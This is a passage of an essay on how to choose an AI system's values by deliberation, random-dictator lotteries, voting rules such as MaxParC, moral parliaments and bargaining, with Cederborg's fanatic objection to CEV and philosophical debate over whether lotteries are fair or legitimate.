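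In each of the three projects, the company decided what to do with the results, whereas in Hard Panel the draw determines whose preferences the model learns.

### Rating alone and deliberating together

Participants in OpenAI's survey worked individually, as the people in PRISM did, and considered each prompt separately. OpenAI acknowledges, for instance, that participants judged answers containing erotica without weighing the safety of children. Collective Constitutional AI also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A group that meets and hears from experts can consider such trade-offs directly.

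Discussion can also produce new options. If K were missing from the list in the running example, a panel that only rated options could not choose it, but a panel that met to discuss them might well think of it. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that randomly selected people, given enough time and information, can find common ground on AI that a large majority of them supports.

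Deliberation makes it more important to include every group. If a rating panel happens to contain no supporters of C, it loses their votes. A deliberating panel also loses their arguments, which might have changed other people's minds.

Who should be on the panel depends on its purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that if annotators provide evidence about difficult questions, developers should favour people with relevant expertise and may exclude others. A lottery among the general public makes more sense if the aim is to learn what the public prefers or to give it a say. Even then, a panel that has changed its mind through discussion no longer reflects public opinion, because most people did not take part. Surveying members before and after the discussion, as Deliberative Polling does, shows how far their views have moved, but the developer must still decide which set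 of answers to use.

A panel can also debate only a few comparisons at length, and even the Hard Panel dataset contained 5,737, or about 40 per person. A deliberating panel is better suited to writing a constitution or settling a few difficult cases, which a developer can then use to generate training data. Frazier's proposed council of 100 Americans would have an even narrower task, choosing among constitutions that other people had written.

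## A random draw as the fallback if bargaining fails

A panel that discusses its options may think of a compromise like K, but its largest group has little reason to accept one if it expects to win the vote. An organiser can change this by announcing that a random draw will pick one stakeholder to decide if they all fail to agree. The draw may never happen, but it serves as the disagreement point, so no side should accept a deal it considers worse than the draw.

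In the running example, everyone would do better by accepting K, which is worth 0.8 to each of them, than by leaving the choice to the draw. Other disagreement points change who gains from a deal:

| If the talks fail | Supporters of A get | Supporters of B get | Supporters of C get | Who gains from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option with the most first choices wins | 1 | 0 | 0 | supporters of B and C |
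| There is no system | 0 | 0 | 0 | everyone |
| One person drawn at random decides | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | everyone |

Under the draw, A's supporters would gain from K even if they were a majority, as long as they made up less than 80 per cent of the group.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, explain the problems with the usual fallbacks. If a majority vote follows failed talks, the majority can wait for the vote instead of bargaining. If nothing changes until everyone agrees, people who prefer the status quo can block a decision indefinitely. A draw favours neither group, and each side's chance of getting its way depends on its size.

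The draw sets the minimum each group will accept but does not determine the deal. A's supporters could insist on a lottery that picks A 56 per cent of the time and K 44 per cent. This would give them an expected 0.912 and everyone else 0.352, which is slightly more than B's supporters could expect from the draw.

### Voting rules with a random fallback

In 2007, Heitzig asked a voting-methods mailing list which rule would elect a good compromise over a majority's favourite, even if people voted strategically. The members soon concluded that only a rule involving chance could do so, because under any other rule a majority can force its favourite through. They also found several lotteries that would elect the compromise with certainty.

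A supporter of A would gain by breaking a pact to name K, so simply drawing a ballot is not enough. Heitzig and Simmons address this with Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), which lets voters make their support conditional on other people's. Each voter rates each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter approves of the option if fewer than 30 per cent of voters do not approve of it.

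To work out who approves of an option, the organiser sorts the ballots by their rating of it, lowest first. The first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots with lower ratings counts as approving, as do all the ballots after it. The organiser then draws one ballot at random. Of the options that this ballot approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins. If everyone gives K a rating above zero, every ballot approves of it, and K wins whichever ballot the organiser draws.

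Suppose A's 45 supporters all rate K at zero, hoping that the others will support it anyway. What happens depends on the others' ratings:

- If the other 55 people rated K at 80, they still approve of it. A wins 45 per cent of the time and K wins 55 per cent, so A's supporters raise their expected benefit from 0.8 to 0.89.
- If the others rated K at 30, their approval lapses. Each ballot then counts only for its voter's favourite, and A's supporters get 0.45.

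Low ratings discourage people from taking advantage of others' support, but they also make the compromise fragile. To deter even one person out of 100, everyone else would have to rate K at 1, and then a single stubborn voter could block the agreement.

MaxParC can also produce a compromise among part of the group. Suppose C's supporters get nothing from K and rate it at zero, while everyone else rates it above 20. K then wins 80 per cent of the time and C wins 20 per cent. The supporters of A and B each expect 0.64, more than under random dictatorship, and C's supporters still expect 0.2.

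The other rule that Heitzig and Simmons study, the Nash Lottery, bargains on the voters' behalf. If r_ix is voter i's rating of option x, the rule chooses the probabilities p_x that maximise

Σ_i log(Σ_x r_ix p_x).

The inner sum is the voter's expected rating. Taking its logarithm heavily penalises leaving anyone close to zero. If people rate the options honestly in the running example, K is certain to win, and would be even if it were worth only 0.45 to everyone. Without K, the rule gives A, B and C probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, the same as random dictatorship. However, the calculation is hard for voters to check, and raising one option's rating can increase another option's chance of winning.

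Heitzig and Simmons tested these rules on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for their least preferred option to 100 for their favourite. Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting averaged about 67, the two new rules averaged 61, and drawing a single ballot averaged 57. Satisfaction varied widely between voters. Under range voting, in which the option with the highest total rating wins, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter was usually at least seven times what the average voter would have lost if MaxParC had been used instead.

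The draw often affected the outcome in these simulations, because the most likely option under MaxParC had an average probability of only about 65 per cent. Many groups therefore did not find a compromise that everyone supported. Heitzig and Simmons consider such rules best suited to frequent, everyday decisions, where luck evens out. They observe that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household. Choosing one value specification for millions of users is closer to the newlyweds' case, unless a widely acceptable compromise is available.

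### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an imaginary lottery to help a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. He pictures a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, acting as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. Unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins.

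If one theory has 51 per cent of the delegates, the imaginary lottery prevents them from ignoring the rest. In Bostrom's example, someone gives egoism a probability of 90 per cent and total utilitarianism 10 per cent. The parliament mostly serves the person's own interests but might have them donate part of their income to reducing threats to humanity's survival, because these threats matter so much under utilitarianism.

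If bargaining fails, Bostrom's lottery has the same effect as a random dictatorship, though he does not describe it as one. Delegates without a deal would vote for their own favourites, and each group of like-minded delegates would expect to win with a probability proportional to its size.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this "proportional chances voting". They distinguish it from random dictatorship because delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 represent a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which few delegates would rank first but none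 would strongly oppose.

Like Bostrom, they lead delegates to expect a random draw but let the option with the most votes win. They acknowledge that real delegates would eventually notice this deception. A developer negotiating with real stakeholders would therefore have to be willing to hold the draw, since promising one without holding it would soon stop encouraging compromise.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the bargaining a mathematical form. They use the weighted Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the option or lottery that maximises

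Π_i (u_i − d_i)^{p_i}.

Here u_i is the value of the result to theory i, d_i is the value of the disagreement point to that theory, and p_i is the person's credence in the theory. The symbol Π means the terms are multiplied together. A theory that would lose little if talks failed is in a strong bargaining position.

"A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty" considers several disagreement points, the outcomes that apply if bargaining fails. One is random dictatorship, another gives each theory its worst available result, and a third is fixed independently, such as doing nothing. The paper does not settle on one, because theories do not literally negotiate and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. With real stakeholders, the organiser can decide what would happen by announcing the fallback in advance.

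Their work also supports bargaining over many questions at once. In one example, a person has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. The donation matters most under the first theory, and the killing matters most under the second. If the person treats the choices separately, the formula recommends a coin toss for each, which has an average value of 0 under both theories. If the person considers them together, they can follow each theory on the choice that matters most under it, which has a value of 9 under both. Stakeholders who bargain over a complete value specification can make similar trades.

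Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively reject the bargaining approach, partly because its results depend on how the choices are grouped. They also object that the formula can rate splitting a charity budget between two causes no higher than a lottery that gives the whole budget to one of them. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the lottery.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

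Yudkowsky applied Bostrom's parliament to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that a superintelligence do what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act where most people's extrapolated wishes agreed and leave people alone where those wishes differed. For example, it would protect people from being killed but would not choose their pizza toppings.

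CEV does not have to follow the majority when some people care more about an issue than others. In the parliament, delegates can use most of their influence on the issues that matter most to the people they represent. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could therefore prevent it if most other people gained little from it.

### Cederborg's objection

The same feature can give power to people who want to hurt others. Thomas Cederborg raised this problem in a 2023 online post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. If the fanatics' delegates vote for this, everyone must negotiate as though it might happen. The other delegates can remove the risk only by offering the fanatics something they prefer to a small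 chance of the maximum punishment, which might be a lesser but still terrible punishment.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, and put numbers on it. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, everyone else's expected value from the draw is

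0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

They would therefore rather let the fanatics take everything than risk the draw. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The fanatics' bargaining power increases with the harm they want to do:

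| Harm, compared with the benefit of the best outcome | Others' expected value from the draw |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.98 |
| 10 times as large | 0.89 |
| 100 times as large | −0.01 |
| 1,000 times as large | −9.01 |

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) emphasises that the worse the harm someone wants to do, the larger the concession they can demand.

### What the objection assumes

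The fanatics must actually want the harm. Someone who only pretends to want it would not choose it after winning the draw, so other people would have less to fear. The others must also be willing to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of a good outcome by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability.

The winner must have the power to carry out the harm. This is plausible for a superintelligence with no limits on its goals, but a current chatbot has far less power. If the worst specification a winner could choose were only as bad as the best is good, the others would still expect 0.98 from the draw and would have little reason to concede.

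Yudkowsky's calculation also assumes that everyone else gets the best outcome whenever a fanatic does not win. If the others disagree among themselves, they gain less from the draw. In the running example, their average benefit from a non-fanatical winner is 0.365, so the draw would become worse than nothing once the harm from a fanatic's win reached about 36 times the benefit of the best outcome.

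The calculation shows the least that the others would accept, but they might negotiate something better. Suppose the two sides divide all available resources, and the fanatics get no value from the others' share or from having no deal. The table shows the share the fanatics would get under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. That share depends on how much the fanatics would value controlling all the resources without hurting anyone, compared with creating hell.

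| Disagreement point | Harmless control worth as much as hell | Worth a tenth as much | Worth a fiftieth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One person drawn at random decides | 2% | 11% | 51% |
| Each side gets its worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the fanatics valued harmless control of resources only a hundredth as much as hell, they would reject anything less than all the resources. Yudkowsky's extreme result therefore depends on the fanatics caring about little besides hurting people. The choice of disagreement point matters even more. Using each side's worst outcome is more dangerous than using the draw, because everyone else then negotiates as though hell were certain if bargaining failed.

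### Replies to the objection

Some critics reply that true fanatics are rare. If only one person in 10,000 were a fanatic and hell were still 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good, everyone else would expect 0.99 from the draw and would give up only about 1 per cent of the best outcome to avoid it. But Cederborg's argument assumes that a sufficiently clever AI could always think of something far worse. Harm 10,000 times as large would restore the fanatics' power. The reply therefore works only if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be compared with the best one. One critic suggested that future minds might feel happiness as intensely as suffering, which would make such a limit more plausible.

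Another reply is that people who want others to suffer forever are confused and would change their minds on reflection. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg points out that the wish to see heretics suffer has recurred throughout history. This shows that people have sincerely held such views, but not that they would still hold them with better information and more careful thought. The reply is also hard to prove, because nobody knows how to extrapolate a person's wishes.

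The organiser could exclude fanatics from the pool, but would first have to identify them. Exclusion would also leave the incentive in place, because whoever in the remaining pool most wanted to harm others would still have an advantage, though perhaps a much smaller one.

Another option is to allow only outcomes that make nobody worse off. Cederborg answers that no outcome would qualify, because among billions of people, someone will consider themselves worse off whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing. A fixed minimum for how the AI treats each person, like the harm floors discussed earlier, is less demanding. It would rule out hell without requiring that everybody benefit, but somebody would have to set the minimum.

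The organiser could also drop the random draw and let the majority decide when talks fail. That would take power away from a small group of fanatics but expose minorities to any united majority. Cederborg imagines a case in which 51 per cent of people would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 per cent hurt as much as possible. Under majority rule they would be certain to win, so they would have no reason to hold back. If a draw might give power to the minority instead, the majority would give up the plan at once.

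Making "nothing happens" the disagreement point avoids both dangers, since neither a fanatic nor a majority can impose anything without agreement. But anyone content with the present situation can hold out. In a negotiation over an AI system's values, that might include the developer, if failure to agree meant keeping a model that already suited it.

Cederborg traces the problem to Yudkowsky's use of the parliament to represent people instead of moral theories. Newberry and Ord argue that a theory cannot gain more influence overall just because it implies that more decisions are extremely important, since its number of delegates depends only on its probability. Cederborg accepts that a theory dedicated to hurting another theory could still dominate the parliament, but few people would find such a theory plausible. Among billions of people, however, some will almost certainly want to hurt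 others.

### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Under Cederborg's own proposal, the AI would consider a preference about a person only if the preference showed concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would ignore a fanatic's wish to punish Steve, for example, unless Steve approved. The fanatics could no longer threaten to have him punished, so his delegate would have no reason to offer them concessions.

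This rule protects everyone equally, without anyone having to decide in advance who counts as a fanatic. Cederborg presents it as a starting point for many possible designs, and considers some such influence necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The rule's effect would depend heavily on how its designers interpreted it. A wish to ban a religion is plainly about the people who practise it, even though it does not name them. A fanatic might claim that punishment would be good for Steve's soul, so the designers would have to decide what counts as concern for his well-being. If Steve were violent, a strict version of the rule would let him veto other people's wish to restrain him, even if that wish were mainly about their own safety.

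## Is a lottery a fair way to treat people who disagree?

Even if nobody in the pool wants to hurt anyone, the people who lose a draw can ask why chance should decide how an AI system treats them. The philosopher John Broome gave an influential answer in *Selecting People Randomly* (1984) and *Fairness* (1990), where he argued that a lottery can be fairer than choosing between people directly.

### Claims and chances

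Broome's theory is about claims. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to them, perhaps because of a need, a right or a debt of gratitude. Needing a good does not always give someone a claim to it. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour they have helped might owe them one, but hardly anyone else does.

On Broome's account, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends only on how people are treated relative to each other. If two patients have equal claims to the only available kidney, giving it to neither is perfectly fair. It would also be a terrible decision, because claims ought to be satisfied where possible. Broome treats satisfying claims as a separate requirement that must be weighed against fairness.

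A coin toss is a compromise between the two requirements. Only one patient gets the kidney, so the outcome is unequal, but both had the same chance of getting it. A coin toss is therefore fairer than just giving the kidney to one of them, but less fair than giving it to neither.

The odds follow from the same principle. If person i has a claim of strength c_i, and chances must be proportional to claims and add up to 1, then person i's chance is

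p_i = c_i / Σ_j c_j.

In a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims, n people with equal claims each have a 1/n chance. If there are two claims and one is three times as strong as the other, the chances are 75 and 25 per cent. Broome defended unequal odds by imagining two equally needy people, one of whom becomes very slightly less needy. He found it implausible that this person's fair chance should drop from 50 per cent to nothing.

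### Scarce goods and automated decisions

Schools have used lotteries to allocate places, and hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. *Position* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that organisations should often use lotteries too when they allocate something scarce with machine learning. Normally, a model scores the candidates and the organisation picks those with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues would instead treat each score as an estimate of the strength of a person's claim, and draw one person at a time, applying Broome's formula in each draw to everyone not yet chosen.

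Suppose three people with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 compete for two places. Their chances in the first round are 45, 30 and 25 per cent. Over both rounds, their chances of getting a place are 79, 65 and 56 per cent. Exact proportionality would require 90, 60 and 50 per cent, so this method somewhat favours weaker claims. Using it to draw a panel would have the same effect.

A fixed ranking does more harm when many organisations share it. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring tools. If ten employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants and all use one ranking, the same 75 people get no interviews. If each employer instead holds its own equal-chance draw, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews is 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent.

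The same reasoning applies to a draw over values. In the running example, if ten developers all adopted the values of one person drawn at random, a supporter of C would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing no developer adopt C. If each developer held its own draw, that chance would fall to about 11 per cent. The argument therefore supports separate draws rather than a shared one.

Jain and colleagues also argue that scores appear more certain than the data can support. In one widely used census dataset, the recorded features of 95 per cent of people appear among both high and low earners. According to MIT News, the researchers base the amount of randomness on how uncertain the model is.

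A lender might use a threshold to turn predictions into decisions, approving everyone with a score of at least 600 and rejecting someone with 599. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, argues that such thresholds are sometimes unfair on Broome's account and that a lottery would be fairer.

### From goods to principles

A talk called *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies Broome's theory to the procedure for choosing an AI system's principles. The speaker, who isn't named in the published abstract, was probably Kate Vredenburgh. She is on the programme of AIH Lab's *The Philosophy of AI* (2025), a Hong Kong event about Gabriel's work, and made a similar case for weighted lotteries at Oxford in *Justification, Decision Thresholds, and Randomness*.

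The speaker accepts Gabriel's view that alignment depends on a fair procedure and asks how to treat stakeholders who disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. Following Broome, the speaker argues for respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which requires some randomness in AI systems' decisions. The abstract cites the scale of these systems, data sharing and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on similar algorithms, as reasons to accept Broome's view.

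Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling also describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In *A Matter of Principle*, they object that targets such as "helpful, honest and harmless" give incomplete guidance and fail to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They want principles to come from fair processes that can meet a standard of public justification. Their abstract does not mention lotteries, so it is not evidence that they would support one. A lottery might be a fair process, but its result would give the losers no reason to think well of the winning principles.

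### Does holding a value give someone a claim?

Broome's theory applies to values only if stakeholders have claims over how an AI system behaves. To have such a claim, a stakeholder must be owed that behaviour, not just want it. A developer plausibly owes something to a user who relies on its system for medical advice, and to a person whose home address a stalker might ask it to find. It is less clear that the developer owes anything to someone who disapproves of how strangers use the system. The fanatics in Cederborg's objection would have no claim to see heretics punished.

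It also matters what people have a claim to. Piller gives the example of a scarce medical treatment that both young and old patients need. The young patients have stronger claims if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if the claim is to treatment when ill. Broome's theory does not settle what people have a claim to, and for AI the answer determines whether a lottery is appropriate.

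| If stakeholders have a claim to | Fairness could mean |
|---|---|
| a system that follows their values | an equal chance of getting one, or an equal share of its behaviour |
| a say in the decision | an equal vote, or an equal chance of being the person who decides |
| decent treatment by the system | the same protections for everyone, without a draw |

A claim to a say in the choice of values is probably the easiest to defend, because it does not imply that the developer owes anyone a particular result. But it weakens the case for a lottery, since voting also gives everyone an equal say. A supporter of lotteries could reply that a lottery gives a permanent minority a chance of winning, which a vote does not.

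### Which chances should be equal?

Giving each person the same chance of being drawn does not give everyone an equal chance of getting what they want. In the running example, supporters of A are more than twice as likely as supporters of C to get their favourite. If all stakeholders have equal claims to a system that follows their values, Broome's principle seems to favour drawing one of the three specifications with equal odds.

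| Method | Chance that supporters of A, B and C get their favourite | Average number who do |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one person | 45%, 35%, 20% | 36.5 |
| Draw A, B or C with equal odds | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33.3 |
| Choose A | 100%, 0%, 0% | 45 |

Philosophers discuss a similar choice, in which a rescuer can save either one person or two others. A coin toss gives all three the same chance, but saving the two satisfies more claims. A weighted lottery could give the pair a two-thirds chance. *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) describes such lotteries as a way to balance comparative fairness (how people are treated relative to each other) with absolute fairness (roughly, whether they get what they have a claim to). Random dictatorship balances the two in a similar way. It is also harder to exploit than a draw between specifications. In a draw between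 three, supporters of one could raise its chance from a third to a half by submitting a second, nearly identical version.

The compromise K does better than any of these methods because it gives everyone the same benefit of 0.8. In Broome's theory, a lottery is only second best, so an organiser who can find a compromise like K has no fairness-based reason to hold one.

Piller discusses a family whose children want different outings on a Sunday afternoon. A parent could offer to draw lots, but each child might rather stay at home than watch the other win. Broome's theory implies that this preference has some merit, since staying at home treats the children equally. A chatbot that declines to take sides on a contested question treats people equally in the same way, unless one side wanted it to decline.

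### Are lotteries only for breaking ties?

Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, notes that several philosophers, including George Sher and Peter Stone, think only exactly equal claims justify a lottery. Brad Hooker defends a similar view with an example in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk and thinks it is completely fair to let the stronger claim win.

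Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery in such a case. He imagines two people who finish a job early, but only one can go home. If their contributions justify odds of 51 to 49, sending the harder worker home denies the other person a 49 per cent chance, while a lottery would at worst reward someone slightly less deserving. If the odds are 90 to 10, sending the harder worker home denies the other person only a 10 per cent chance, and a lottery might reward someone who did a ninth as much work. Piller concludes that a weighted lottery is fairer overall only when claims are close, and finds that Broome recommended such lotteries only in those cases.

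Broome also argued that if lotteries were used only to break exact ties, the smallest difference between claims would always outweigh the value of giving everyone a chance. Vredenburgh offers a new argument against this restriction, aimed at decision criteria that are arbitrary and highly standardised.

Piller's limit matters for AI because people's stakes in a system can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 people depend on a mental-health chatbot and another 99,000 merely have opinions about it. If each user's claim is nine times as strong as each outsider's, a draw of one person, weighted by strength of claim, picks a user only about 8 per cent of the time. By Piller's reasoning, drawing from the users alone would probably be fairer.

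Critics also object that nobody can calculate the right weights and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Piller answers that some claims are easy to measure, such as those based on hours worked. Where only a rough comparison is possible, an organiser could choose the odds at random from a plausible range. If one person is about to lose an arm and another a finger, he suggests a range of about 75 to 98 per cent for the first person's chance of winning. Jain and colleagues point out that measuring claims is no harder than measuring what other allocation methods require.

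### What a chance is worth to the losers

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance*, doubts that a chance is worth anything to the people who lose. He compares it to a can opener given to each of several hungry people before organisers decide who gets the only can of food. Everyone has a reason to want an opener at that point, but it would be a mean joke to tell those who go hungry that at least they each got one.

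In another of Henning's examples, two people need rescuing and only one can survive. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you are one of the two and think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's, Henning sees no reason for you to prefer the coin toss. Your chance of survival is the same either way, and treating that chance as an extra benefit would count it twice.

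Piller replies that Henning misunderstands Broome. Broome called a chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which Piller takes to mean that a lottery partly satisfies the demands of fairness, not that the loser receives a substitute for the good. The loser can say that the procedure treated them as the winner's equal.

Spiekermann offers a reason to prefer the coin toss to the piece of paper. He argues that losers deserve a true explanation that says "you could easily have won". A fresh coin toss allows this, because a tiny change in the throw would have reversed the result. He contrasts it with reusing people's lottery numbers from a university admissions draw held decades earlier. A different number might have sent the loser to another city and led to different friends and a different life, so the winner would hardly have been the same person.

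The hidden lottery in ordinary preference training fails this test for most people, because they were never in the labelling pool and so could not easily have been the annotator who decided a question.

Telling someone that they had a chance to win the lottery may not satisfy them if they object to the result on moral grounds. Suppose a person who thinks an AI system should never help with assisted dying loses the draw. They object to what the system will do to other people, and having had a chance to prevent it does not answer that objection. This explanation works better for disagreements about how the system treats the losers themselves.

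People who lose the lottery may also encounter the winning values every time they use the system, so their loss lasts longer than in most of the philosophers' examples. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses Gerard Vong's criticism that Broome's lotteries are unfair in cases that extend over time. This criticism is one reason to consider repeating the draw.

There is also some evidence that people dislike lotteries. In an experiment reported in *Rituals of Reason* (2022), participants voted on how to allocate a reward to half of them. They showed an aversion to lotteries compared with unpredictable procedures that people could interpret as rewarding merit. This does not make lotteries unfair, but it suggests that organisers cannot assume people will welcome one.

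### Is there a duty to hold a lottery?

Henning argues that nobody has shown that people have a duty to hold lotteries, even when claims are exactly equal, though he does not think lotteries are wrong.

A common argument for lotteries is that they keep bias out of a decision. Henning replies that other methods can do this too. A rescuer could pick a random day of the year and save the person whose birthday comes next. If one person's birthday falls a week before the other's, their chances are very unequal, but the method leaves no room for prejudice. Henning thinks a rescuer with no bad motives is permitted to simply pick someone. If we distrust people too much to allow this, he adds, we should also distrust their judgment that the claims are equal.

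This is less persuasive when a developer is choosing. A developer knows what each specification says and may have a commercial interest in the result, so nobody else can be sure it had no bad reason for its choice. Vredenburgh also defends lotteries against the objection that they are morally no better than other arbitrary choices. But a developer who would bias a direct choice could also bias a lottery's list of options or its pool, as Henning's point about distrust implies.

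Another argument for a duty relies on consent. If two people who share a car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim to use it that day. Henning objects that a rescuer usually cannot ask the people in danger whether they agree. If they would accept a lottery only because they feared worse treatment otherwise, they would be consenting under duress.

An organiser can at least ask stakeholders to agree to a lottery over an AI system's values, although whether those who agree must then obey the result is a separate question. Their agreement may still be given under duress, since they might accept a lottery only because the developer would otherwise decide alone.

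### Dividing behaviour instead of drawing

Spiekermann reports wide agreement that a lottery is appropriate only when there are more claims than units of a good and the good cannot be divided without serious damage. A kidney meets the second condition, but an AI system's behaviour often does not, because a developer can vary it by user, topic or time.

Dividing by user is the simplest option. If each stakeholder had a version of the system that followed their favourite specification, everyone in the running example would get a benefit of 1, which is better than K. This works well for matters that mainly affect the user, such as tone and humour, but fails when users can harm other people. For example, a woman's chatbot may refuse to track people down, but that doesn't protect her if her stalker's chatbot agrees to do it.

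A developer could also follow each group's values on the topics that group cares about most, much like the trades in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining example. Supporters of C might get their way on privacy and concede on political questions. This helps only if the groups care most about different topics.

Henning's work suggests dividing by time. He imagines an institution that must repeatedly choose between saving a man and saving a woman. If it tossed a coin each time, it might save far more men than women by chance. It could instead alternate, tossing a coin only to decide who comes first. Henning then argues that even this toss is unnecessary, because a quota would guarantee equal numbers whichever order officials chose.

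A system could similarly follow A on 45 days out of 100, B on 35 and C on 20. A fresh draw each day would also give C 20 days on average, but the actual number would usually be between 12 and 28.

The weakness of a timetable is that users can wait for the day when the system will do what they want. Making a new draw for each question has a similar problem, since users can keep asking. If only C allows some request, a user has an 89 per cent chance of getting the system's help at least once in ten attempts. If the request is dangerous, one success may be enough to cause harm.

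The case for a lottery is therefore strongest for behaviour that affects people other than the user, must stay the same over time and has no widely acceptable compromise. One example might be whether an AI agent should report a user's suspected crimes to the police.

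## Would a lottery give the result authority?

Even a perfectly fair draw can lack legitimacy. A procedure is legitimate if people have reason to accept its result even when they lose. If a stranger drew lots among 100 people for the right to live in your flat, you would have no reason to move out when you lost, even though you had the same chance as everyone else.

David Estlund distinguishes legitimacy from authority, as Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. A state has legitimacy if the process behind its laws makes it permissible to enforce them, and authority if its commands can create duties. For an AI system, legitimacy concerns whether a developer may build the lottery winner's values into a product that the losers will also use. Authority concerns whether the losers then have a duty to go along with the result, for instance by not tricking the model into breaking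 its specification.

### Equal influence without majority rule

The political philosopher Ben Saunders (2010) argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that a random ballot, which he calls lottery voting, can be as democratic as a majority vote. He calls a group democratic if its decisions respond appropriately to its members' expressed wishes, and politically equal if every member has equal influence over its decisions or an equal chance of influence. Lottery voting meets both conditions, because each vote an option gets raises its chances and every voter has the same chance of deciding the result, which is 1 per cent in a group of 100.

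Lottery voting does not guarantee that the option with the most votes wins, but Saunders argues that neither democracy nor equality requires this. The political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom had claimed that if a minority prevails over a majority, its votes must have had greater weight. Lottery voting is a counterexample. If C wins in the running example with 20 votes out of 100, each of those ballots still had the same chance of being drawn as each of the 45 for A.

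Saunders thinks majority rule may even be undemocratic when the same people always lose, because they effectively have no influence. He accepts that some minorities, such as the Ku Klux Klan, ought to lose, but because their policies are unjust rather than because they are few. He concludes that lottery voting has some merit in some circumstances, and that the choice between it and majority rule will probably depend on facts such as whether there is a permanent minority.

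Unlike Amar, Saunders suggests that groups could use lottery voting to make decisions directly, which is closer to choosing an AI system's values. But his point about permanent minorities concerns people who lose repeatedly, so it supports a series of draws more strongly than a single draw.

### Why not toss a coin?

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that if majority decisions bind people, something besides fairness must explain why. He is replying to theorists who hold that democratic decisions are legitimate simply because the procedure treats voters equally. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do, since no procedure is fairer to two people who want different things. But he assumes that choosing laws by coin toss would neither give anyone a strong moral reason to obey them nor justify the state in enforcing them.

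Estlund argues that adding a discussion beforehand does not help if fairness is still the only aim. Suppose stakeholders debate the options and the organiser then gives an equal chance to every option that anybody still supports. In the running example, A, B and C would each win a third of the time. Estlund calls this a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip" and argues that it is as fair as a vote. People who think a vote after discussion is better must therefore believe that discussion and voting lead to better decisions.

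Estlund's own standard therefore requires a legitimate procedure to be fair. People must also be able to defend it, in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, as the most accurate of the procedures that do better than chance. The result binds people because of how the group reached it, even when it is wrong.

Estlund and Saunders both distinguish a random ballot from a coin toss. Estlund calls a rule that picks a random citizen to decide "Queen for a Day", and notes that it favours popular options. Saunders (2006) objects that a coin toss between options set in advance ignores people's votes altogether. He writes that one might defend it as a fair division, but not as democratic.

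However, Estlund's reply still applies in part to the random ballot. He argues that fairness gives no reason to let an option's chance depend on how many people support it. A defender of the random ballot therefore needs another reason, but the obvious ones favour ordinary voting. If the aim is to give more people what they want, choosing the most popular option does better on average. One critic of Estlund says that voting differs from a coin toss because it tends to select what most people think best. A random ballot does this less reliably, since in the running example it fails to select the most popular option 55 per cent of the time.

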